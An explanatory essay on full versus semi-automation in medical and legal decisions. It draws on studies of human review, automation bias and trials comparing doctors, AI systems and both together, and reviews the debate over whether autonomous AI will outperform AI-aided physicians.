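# Full automation and semi-automation in legal and clinical decision-making

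## What full and semi-automation mean in law and medicine

Doctors, lawyers and judges make decisions about other people, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy or whether a defendant should await trial at home. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in many of these decisions and make a few of them outright. Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without a professional approving that case. Under semi-automation, the system advises, drafts or sorts, and a professional makes or approves the decision. Regulators in medicine have so far leaned towards semi-automation. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician in the loop* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. They doubt that this review protects patients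 as reliably as regulators assume. Much depends on what the professional does with the output, which varies a good deal within semi-automation.

### One prescription under five arrangements

A patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablets for six years asks her clinic for another three months' supply. The right answer is nearly always yes, but occasionally the clinic should wait. Some blood-pressure drugs can harm the kidneys, so somebody should check a recent blood test first. The ibuprofen she has started buying for a sore knee, which her record does not mention, adds to the risk.

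The doctor can decide alone, looking at the record, the latest readings and the blood test, perhaps phoning the patient, and then signing the prescription. Alternatively, the AI can advise her by suggesting renewal in a line beside the request, and she checks what she wants and writes the prescription herself. The AI can also draft the prescription, filling in the drug, dose and quantity, but nothing reaches the pharmacy until the doctor approves it. Advising and drafting are both semi-automation, and in both the doctor is a human in the loop, a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect.

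In the other two arrangements, the system sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy. Both are full automation, since no professional approves the individual renewal. In the first, a doctor reads a sample afterwards, say one renewal in twenty every Friday. She is then a human on the loop, who monitors decisions and can intervene. In the second, nobody checks, and a mistake comes to light only when a pharmacist queries it or the patient falls ill.

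Utah has begun to let an AI system renew some prescriptions, but full automation has a longer and worse record in public administration. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and, if they didn't answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. No official looked at the case. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not an exact measure of what the reviewers added, and the error rate with review was still high. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud finding.

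Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that approving every renewal and sampling some of them afterwards differ in kind, not just in strictness. A person who approves every renewal is in the loop, and no decision is issued without her, whereas a person who samples them is on the loop, where decisions are issued by default and she can change their course. When she reads the Friday sample, the patients already have their tablets, so her corrections mostly affect the system's future behaviour. If the clinic held the week's renewals until she had finished, she could still stop a bad one before it did any harm.

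A fully automated system can also include escalation, passing cases it should not decide to a professional. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a paper on European rules for medical software, discusses the example of a prostate-scan reader that sends uncertain scans to manual review and lets its users pass poor-quality images to a radiologist. In the renewal example, a missing blood test could easily trigger escalation, but the ibuprofen could do so only if the system asked about it.

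### When approval is only a click

Nominal review is human approval that the rules require but that involves no real examination of the case. For example, a doctor with eighty AI-drafted prescription renewals in her queue and ten minutes before her next patient will probably approve them without examining each one. The clinic formally has a human in the loop, but its patients get roughly the same decisions they would get if the AI decided alone.

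Human review in clinics and law firms can weaken without anyone choosing it. AI systems produce work faster than people can evaluate it, so the reviewer becomes a bottleneck. According to LexBlog (2026), which discusses legal practice, organisations usually respond by cutting back the review, sometimes informally, and look less closely as their trust grows. A Viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), attributes a similar decline in hospitals to time pressure and institutional constraints.

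Duke Health's *Comment* reports four conditions for real review set out by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Another paper, *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, adds that reviewers must not accept nearly all outputs, which a hospital could check from its own logs. The check is imperfect because a very good system would also have a very high acceptance rate.

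Many people read the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux conclude that a rubber stamp can satisfy that requirement, and that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop might protect people better. Their argument is conceptual, and data are needed to show whether carefully reviewing a sample of decisions catches more harm than hurriedly approving all of them.

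### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers faced these problems decades earlier, in cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-level scale. In the plain-language version on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, the human does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer recommends one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it acts without involving the human. The doctor who takes advice on a renewal is at about level 4, and the doctor who approves drafts is at level 5. The line between semi-automation and full automation falls between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 the decision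 takes effect if nobody vetoes it.

The paper's second idea is that designers can automate each stage of a decision to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A clinic might let software pull the patient's record and summarise it with no human check, leave the choice to the doctor, and send the prescription electronically. A lawyer might leave the search for precedents to a machine and choose the argument herself. In both cases a professional makes the decision, but a fully automated step has selected the material she relies on. If the summary leaves out an abnormal kidney result, the doctor can think carefully about renewing the prescription and still get it wrong. LexBlog makes a similar complaint about law, that the human is in the loop for only "a narrow slice of the process".

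The model has lasted well as a vocabulary but has been less successful at predicting how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with one of their critics that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions and observations often fail to match. Someone who knows that a clinic works at level 5 still does not know how carefully its doctors read the drafts.

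Medicine has since developed its own scales. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies AI services for the codes that US doctors use in billing. "Assistive" software presents relevant data without drawing a conclusion. "Augmentative" software produces a new measure, such as a risk score. "Autonomous" software interprets the data itself and has three levels. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject the recommendation. Level II gives a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts treatment and continues unless a physician steps in. Level I is therefore semi-automation, even though it is classed as autonomous. The word "autonomous" on a product may mean only that the software reaches its recommendation unaided, so a buyer has to ask separately who decides whether to act on it.

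### Bainbridge's ironies

Anyone who plans to have a person supervise a machine should consider how the job affects that person. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, did this for industrial plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that includes taking over when something goes wrong.

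The operator is then badly placed to take over. Manual skill decays without use, knowledge is harder to recall the less often it is needed, and people acquire useful knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. A formerly expert operator who has spent years watching dials may have become an inexperienced one, and he has to step in when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

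Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" reports from earlier experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Moreover, if managers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no clear grounds for overruling it. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task". She recommended regular spells of manual control or practice on a simulator, and noted the irony that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest spending on human training.

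Some parts of this apply to a clinic better than others. Unlike a plant operator facing an emergency, a doctor with an odd renewal request has time to look things up or ring a colleague. But if the system handles 95 of every 100 requests and escalates five, she sees only the hard cases and loses sight of the ordinary patients who make an odd one stand out. Deskilling is the loss of a professional's unaided ability after regular use of AI. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, separate it from "never-skilling", where trainees meet the AI so early that they never acquire the ability. They think deskilling becomes a legitimate worry only once a task is completely automated, which in their view remains far off. Bainbridge's reasoning gives little support to that threshold, since a doctor who only approves drafts has also stopped practising the skill. Researchers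 have begun to look for deskilling in colonoscopy, where the doctor still holds the instrument.

### What is special about professional work

A plant operator answers to an employer, while a doctor or lawyer also holds a licence that a public or professional body grants after long training and can revoke. An AI system ordinarily holds no such licence, so when it makes a decision alone, someone must determine who is responsible for it.

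Professionals also owe a duty to an individual patient or client, and a system that performs well on average can be wrong for that person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. If such a patient is harmed, a court will judge negligence by asking whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional. Nobody wrote that standard with software in mind, and it can change as use of the software spreads.

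Mistakes in law and medicine can stay hidden for years or never be discovered, whereas a fault in a boiler's controls soon becomes obvious. A tumour that a radiologist missed may surface three years later, in another hospital. If a judge detains a defendant who would have come back for trial, nobody ever learns that he would have. A client may die without knowing that his will was badly drafted, leaving his heirs to discover the fault. Reviewers can therefore grow careless for a long time without seeing any bad results, and the people who maintain the AI system do not see them either.

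### What the arrangements trade against each other

Most arguments about automation start with accuracy, which takes two numbers to describe. Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 20 of them have. The test flags 18 of the 20, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, is 90%. It clears 931 of the 980 healthy people, so its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, is 95%. The other 49 healthy people get a false alarm, so only 18 of the 67 people flagged are ill. A doctor who checks only the flagged cases can remove false alarms but won't find the two patients the test missed. Setting the test to flag more readily might catch one of them and raise the false alarms to 98. The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for fraud.

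The hope behind semi-automation is that a human and an AI together will do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. Researchers in medical informatics have treated this almost as a law, but *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) argues that recent results contradict it.

Whether a professional and an AI do better together depends on when the professional defers to the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to do nothing when the system gives none, despite available evidence to the contrary. Researchers study it by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. This bias leads to over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong AI output that the professional could have corrected. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct output. Warning people against one mistake can easily push them towards the other.

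Loss of skill takes longer to appear. A clinic that becomes more accurate this year by using AI may find in ten years that its doctors cannot work without the system or tell when it has failed.

Accountability concerns who must explain a decision and put it right. A patient can ask a doctor for reasons, but there may be nobody to ask about a fully automated refusal. Crootof and colleagues count accountability among nine possible reasons for keeping a person involved. The first is correcting the system's mistakes, but others have little to do with accuracy, such as respecting the dignity of the person concerned, deliberately slowing the process, and protecting jobs.

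Liability concerns who pays when a decision causes harm. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while the AI flags it as suspicious. If she follows the AI, the patient may go through a needless procedure. If she overrides the AI and it was right, the patient's cancer is diagnosed late and she may be sued. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person whose role is to take the blame for results they had little power to change.

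Cost and access, however, favor automation. A doctor's time is expensive, and an automated prescription renewal costs very little. Without the AI, a patient who cannot get an appointment before her tablets run out may get no prescription at all.

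## Diagnosis by doctors, by AI and by both together

To test whether doctors and AI systems diagnose better together than either does separately, researchers give the same cases to doctors alone, doctors with an AI, and the AI alone. In most diagnostic trials so far, doctors with an AI have done better than doctors without one, but no better than the AI alone.

### Trials on written cases

Much of the present debate goes back to a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues published in 2024. Fifty physicians worked through up to six vignettes, short written cases giving a patient's history, examination and test results. One group could use GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI that is now several generations old, and the other had only conventional resources such as medical reference sites. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it,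 a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

GPT-4's 92% is a share of the available marks, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. Graders marked each case out of 19, with 15 marks for listing plausible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one, and only four for the final diagnosis and the next steps. A doctor who recognises the disease at once but writes little about the alternatives can score badly.

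Goh's team suspected that the doctors had too little practice in prompting the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same vignettes and marking scheme but changed how doctors and the model worked together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, then to set out where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed and to critique each diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and scored 85%. The other 43 wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's and scored 82%. Clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75%, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87%.

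The differences between the assisted clinicians and GPT-4 were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the clinicians matched GPT-4, because GPT-4's score when working alone is based on only 30 answers. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the 43 clinicians who then consulted the AI, so some of their improvement may have come from thinking about the case twice.

The order of work affected the AI too. In a sample of cases where GPT-4 went first, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time. Where the clinician went first and pasted her answers in with the case, it included all three 48% of the time, although it was told to disregard them. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may get an answer that repeats her own. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points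 higher than those who saw it second.

Even doctors trained to use an LLM have scored lower than the LLM alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that 58 physicians completed after training in AI. Those with an LLM scored 71.4% without taking longer, and those without one scored 42.6%. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Sánchez calls Goh's trial the only randomised one on open-ended diagnosis, and concludes that AI has so far helped doctors with bounded tasks, such as spotting cancers on mammograms, but not with diagnostic reasoning. Everett's trial and the one in Pakistan suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic.

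Goh and colleagues also published a trial in 2025 on management decisions, meaning what to do for the patient once the likely problem is known. The 92 physicians scored six or seven points higher with GPT-4 than without it, and their scores with it were about the same as those of GPT-4 alone.

A few doctors using an AI have diagnosed more cases correctly than the AI did alone. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) used 82 difficult cases of hormone disease from published reports and measured how often the first diagnosis named was correct. PULSE, an LLM-based system that also searches the medical literature, was right in 57% of cases. Without help, junior specialists averaged 35%, trainees 23%, and the one senior specialist scored 66%. Five junior specialists made a diagnosis, looked at PULSE's answer and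 then reconsidered. Their final scores were between 48% and 56%, far better than before but all below PULSE's. Six other doctors had PULSE's output from the start and scored between 45% and 62%. At least two did better than PULSE alone, but by only two and four cases, which could easily be luck.

### What written cases leave out

Before a vignette reaches the doctor or the AI, somebody has interviewed and examined the patient, ordered the tests and left out irrelevant details. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial did not assess this work. They add that LLMs may have an advantage with vignettes because they train on a lot of text in that format. A reader commenting on an essay by the oncologist Vinay Prasad argues that if an expert has already made the case complete and true, a doctor who reviews the AI's answer has no false premises to correct. In a clinic, the doctor may be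 the only one who notices that an old diagnosis in the record was never right.

Some newer studies use real clinical data. Brodeur and colleagues, writing in *Science* in April 2026, gave the unedited records of 76 emergency cases from a Boston hospital to o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed to reason in steps. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) describes the comparison. The model and attending physicians each offered diagnoses at three moments: on arrival, at first contact with a doctor and on admission to a ward. Two doctors marked the answers without knowing which were the model's. The model matched or beat the physicians each time, and its lead was largest on arrival, when the least information was available.

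This is good evidence that tidy vignettes do not fully explain the high scores. However, the researchers did not test physicians using the model on the same cases, and the model worked from text that clinicians had written. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that LLMs are good at using information a physician has gathered or at questioning a patient, but poor at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient or phoning other people. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment now and who can go home, which a diagnostic score does not measure.

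Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 real visits in which an AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and a doctor then saw the patient with the AI's recommendations available. According to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), the AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' in 67.1%. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the visits were for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, at an online urgent-care service, and that the AI declined to give a recommendation about a fifth of the time. The doctors could see the AI's advice but may not have read it.

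Patients care most about whether they get better. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM advised clinicians treating real patients. The clinicians' notes on diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but treatment failed just as often as without the LLM. None of these studies compared the health outcomes of patients treated by an AI alone with those of patients whose doctor used the same AI.

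### When adding a human helped

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that humans and AI together did better than humans alone where humans outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed humans. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

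"Lowered" here means lower than the AI alone, so a doctor may gain a great deal from the AI and still count as a case where adding a human made the result worse. The doctors in Pakistan, for example, gained almost 30 points but still scored below the LLM. For a clinic that cannot or will not let an AI act alone, the relevant comparison is between doctors with and without AI, and by that measure the AI usually helps.

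A plausible reason for the pattern is that someone who is better at a task than the AI can also tell when the AI is wrong, while someone who is worse has to guess which of them is wrong when they disagree.

### The arithmetic of review

A simple formula shows why the same reviewer can improve one system and damage another. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct answers. Their joint accuracy is then

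*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

A reviewer who corrects 40% of an AI's errors (*c* = 0.4) and spoils 6% of its correct answers (*w* = 0.06) can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right 80% of the time, 1,000 cases contain 200 errors, of which she corrects 80. She also spoils 48 of the 800 correct answers, so accuracy rises to 83.2%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she corrects 40 of the 100 errors but spoils 54 of the 900 correct answers, so accuracy falls to 88.6%. Review raises accuracy only while the AI's own accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *w*), which is about 87% for this reviewer.

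Accuracy weights all errors equally, although some harm patients more than others. If *H* is the average harm of an error the doctor catches and *h* is the average harm of one she adds, her review reduces total harm when (1 − *a*)*cH* is greater than *awh*. With the 90% system, the errors she catches must be, on average, more than 1.35 times as harmful as those she adds.

| AI alone | Errors caught per 1,000 | Errors added per 1,000 | Accuracy after review | *H*/*h* needed to break even |
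|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 48 | 83.2% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 40 | 54 | 88.6% | 1.35 |
| 95% | 20 | 57 | 91.3% | 2.85 |
| 99% | 4 | 59 | 93.5% | 14.85 |

A ratio of 1.35 is not hard to reach. Suppose that 10 of the 40 errors she catches are missed heart attacks and the other 30 are needless scans. If a missed heart attack does 20 times the harm of a needless scan, she prevents 230 units of harm. If two of the 54 errors she adds are missed heart attacks and the rest are needless scans, she causes 92 units. The patients are better off, even though more of them get a wrong answer. But a reviewer who tends to dismiss the AI's correct warnings as false alarms would add missed heart attacks, and review would do more harm than one would expect from the accuracy figures.

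This example probably assumes too good a reviewer. PULSE got 47 of Huang and colleagues' 82 cases right and 35 wrong. Their published percentages imply that each of the five junior specialists who reconsidered after seeing its answer was right in at most three of those 35 cases, so *c* was below 0.09. Each was wrong in four to ten of the 47 cases that PULSE got right, so *w* was between 0.09 and 0.21. Among the six doctors who had PULSE's output from the start, *c* ranged from 0.09 to 0.40 and *w* from 0.13 to 0.43. None of these doctors had a *w* as low as 0.06, but they were trainees and junior specialists working on very hard cases, and experienced doctors might do much better on ordinary ones.

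Both *c* and *w* also change as the AI improves. The errors that remain are likely to be subtle, so *c* may fall. A doctor who trusts the system more will overturn fewer correct answers, but she will also let more errors through. If she trusts it completely, both numbers reach zero and her review is nominal. Trials in which researchers plant errors in the AI's advice show that trained doctors do let some through. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one such trial in Lahore.

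Reviewing fewer cases can work better than reviewing all of them. Imagine that the 90% system is right in 97.5% of 800 routine cases but in only 60% of 200 difficult ones. If it escalates the difficult cases and the same reviewer checks only those, accuracy rises to 92.5%, instead of falling to 88.6% as it does when the reviewer checks every case. This achieves complementarity without improving either the AI or the doctor, but the AI must be able to tell which cases are difficult. Everett and colleagues list reliable confidence estimates among the advances that would help. The urgent-care AI's practice of declining to advise on a fifth of its cases may therefore have been useful.

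### When the doctor and the AI share their evidence

The formula does not explain why one reviewer helps and another does harm. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer an explanation based on what the two parties know. They define the value of a piece of information as the amount by which it would reduce the expected loss from a decision if the decision-maker used it perfectly. If *v*(*H*) is the value of what the doctor knows, where *H* now stands for her information, and *v*(*A*, *H*) is the value of her information and the AI's together, then the AI adds

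*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*).

The AI's advice can never have negative value for a perfect decision-maker, who could always ignore it. Real doctors combine evidence imperfectly, so the model subtracts a penalty from that value. The advice makes a doctor's decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the value. An AI can therefore be excellent on its own but of little use as an adviser if it mostly repeats what the doctor already knows.

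The mistake in the model is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, and a positive blood test multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, so the doctor should now put the chance at 50%. She then asks an AI, which has read the same blood test and reports that the result points strongly to the disease. If she treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, she counts the blood test twice and arrives at 80%. She may then start a treatment that the evidence does not justify.

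As the AI improves, the best arrangement depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the doctor's. With little overlap, even an imperfect doctor gains from the AI, and the pair does best until the AI is so strong that her mistakes in combining the evidence outweigh the value of her own information. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her worse, so she should not see its advice. As the AI gets stronger, the pair becomes the best option, until the AI is strong enough that it should act alone. With heavy overlap, the pair is never best, and diagnosis should pass directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone.

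All of these paths end in full automation, but partly because doctors in the model keep making the same mistake while the AI improves. If they learn to ask which evidence the AI has already used, the pair stays ahead of the AI alone for longer. The model is also a reason to interpret the vignette trials cautiously. Doctor and AI read the same page in these trials, so the doctor can't learn anything further by seeing the patient. Her medical knowledge may still differ from the AI's, but she has lost one of the main ways she could contribute.

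### The argument that AI alone will be best

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay that turned these findings into a forecast. It is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health-policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* runs roughly as follows:

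1. Generative AI already equals or beats doctors at five cognitive tasks: drawing information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving fast and doctors lose skill when they rely on it.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together.
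4. In cognitive work, therefore, AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI.

They expect such systems to be ready for some, and perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, and accept that surgery and other physical procedures still need people.

Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in *The Medical Republic*, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in health care. Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests do not make the argument wrong, but the essay is an opinion piece, so its choice of which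 studies to believe is worth checking.

#### Whether AI is already better at the five tasks

There is plenty of evidence that AI can outperform doctors, though most of it comes from simulations. Medical Economics lists the main studies. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges approved of how Google's conversational system AMIE drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 hard cases, but those doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In one trial with real patients, people with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under usual care.

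Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, grants that AI will often beat doctors when given a curated set of facts, but he doubts whether it can get those facts from a patient. He cites an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which an AI diagnosed much less well when laypeople described the case than when it read a clinical vignette. Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the laypeople were passing on somebody else's symptoms. They argue that a volunteer might turn "the worst headache of my life" into "a bad headache", but a patient with that headache would not. They also point to AMIE and to the 461 urgent-care visits.

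The objection to the Oxford study is fair, but AMIE's patients were actors who had learned their symptoms from a script, and the urgent-care visits were for simple complaints. We don't yet know whether an AI can take a good history from a frightened or confused patient with several illnesses.

Some of the authors' choices of evidence also favor AI working alone. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable for judging how good AI is now. But they then rely on Goh's trial, which used GPT-4, to show how badly doctors work with AI. Nearly a third of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in Everett's a year later. By the same reasoning that excludes the older models,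 a trial with so many inexperienced users is poor evidence of how well doctors work with AI now.

Doing well at five separate tasks may not mean doing well at the whole job. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that appeared before the essay, describes a Stanford experiment in which researchers built a diagnostic system from the best available AI agent for each subtask. That system reached 67.7% accuracy, while a system of weaker agents that worked together better reached 77.4%.

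#### Whether the gap will widen

Few critics dispute that AI will keep improving. Prasad finds the essay's central claim entirely plausible and notes that AI already proves mathematical results that no human could. The claim that doctors lose skill is less well supported, because the direct evidence for it comes mainly from colonoscopy.

#### Whether doctors make a better AI worse

The argument depends mostly on this premise, which the reviews by Vaccaro and others support as a description of experiments so far. The paper attributes the pattern to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Epocrates reports that algorithm aversion appears in about 75% of studies of it and is strongest among experts. The paper also mentions chess, where a strong player with a computer could once beat a computer alone, but by 2017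 the computer alone was better.

The evidence is weaker as a basis for forecasts. Most of the experiments left people to use an AI's advice as they chose, and Everett and colleagues raised doctors' scores from 75% to as much as 85% without changing the underlying model. Selective escalation could, in theory, improve results more. In chess, moreover, both players can see the whole board, whereas a doctor may know things about the patient that the AI does not.

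The essay extends the claim to humans "in (or on) the loop", which goes beyond its evidence, because the reviews concern people who take part in individual decisions. A doctor who only checks a sample of an AI's diagnoses afterwards cannot make those diagnoses worse. She may mislead the developers, but nobody in this debate has measured how often that happens.

#### Whether the best diagnosis means the best care

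Most professional replies concern the last step, from performance on tasks to care as a whole. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. Ranji supports this objection by pointing out that hospitals have spent decades measuring whether doctors follow recommended processes, and have learned that better scores often don't make patients healthier. He wants trials that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience before anyone replaces clinicians.

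Wachter compares the doctor to a hotel doorman. A manager who thinks the doorman's job is to open the door will replace him with an automatic door, and only then discover what else he did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman does not kill anybody, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year in the United States. That figure indicates how much room there is for improvement, but not how many of those patients an AI acting alone would have diagnosed correctly or what new errors it would have made. Prasad accepts that patients need comfort but doubts that it has to come from a specialist, and suggests that an AI and a kind local nurse might serve a cancer patient better than a trip to a distant clinic.

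The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, does not dispute the accuracy figures. Its position paper of August 2026 does not mention the essay but defends the view that the essay attacks. As RheumNow (2026) quotes it, a physician's use of AI should "respect and promote — not replace" independent clinical judgment that reflects the patient's needs and values. This is a claim about who ought to decide, so no diagnostic trial could refute it. Acting on it may lead to worse decisions, however. Doctors best protect their independent judgment by forming a view before they look at the AI's, and in Everett's trial the clinicians who worked in that order did worse on the decisions that affect treatment. In October the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected on grounds other than patients' results. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is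 better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports their complaint that calling AI smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise.

Rodman, who worked on both Everett's trial and the *Science* study, accepts more of the essay's case than most of its critics do. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article in which he and a colleague, Parsons, concede that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that a clinician must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the result. A doctor could do all of that while leaving the diagnosis to the AI. She would then be accountable for treatment based on a judgment she did not make, and she might make that judgment worse if she checked it every time.

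## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

Whether a doctor's review improves an AI's decisions depends on how many of the AI's mistakes the doctor catches. Ordinary trials measure this badly, because a good system makes few mistakes. Researchers therefore deliberately show doctors wrong advice, either by writing it themselves and presenting it as an AI's or by selecting cases that a real AI got wrong. Doctors miss many of these errors, even when they have long experience or training in AI.

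### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast images that helps determine what happens to the patient next. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image, which they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

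Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers scored 81.3% with right suggestions and 24.8% with wrong ones. The most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), scored 82.3% and 45.5%. Dratsch said he was surprised that the experts did so badly.

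The drop from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm, because it compares wrong advice with right advice, and nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. If unaided readers would have scored 60%, wrong advice lowered their score by 40 points and right advice raised it by 20. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists of all levels, but not how often it does so in a screening clinic. Still, if the very experienced readers behaved this way at work, their review would lower the accuracy of any system that was right more than about 72% of the time.

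### Wrong flags and missing flags

Automation bias can lead a doctor to accept a wrong flag from an AI, or to assume that an unflagged image is normal. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested for both errors with a commercial AI product. Ten readers from England's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same images with the AI, and a camera tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly flagged.

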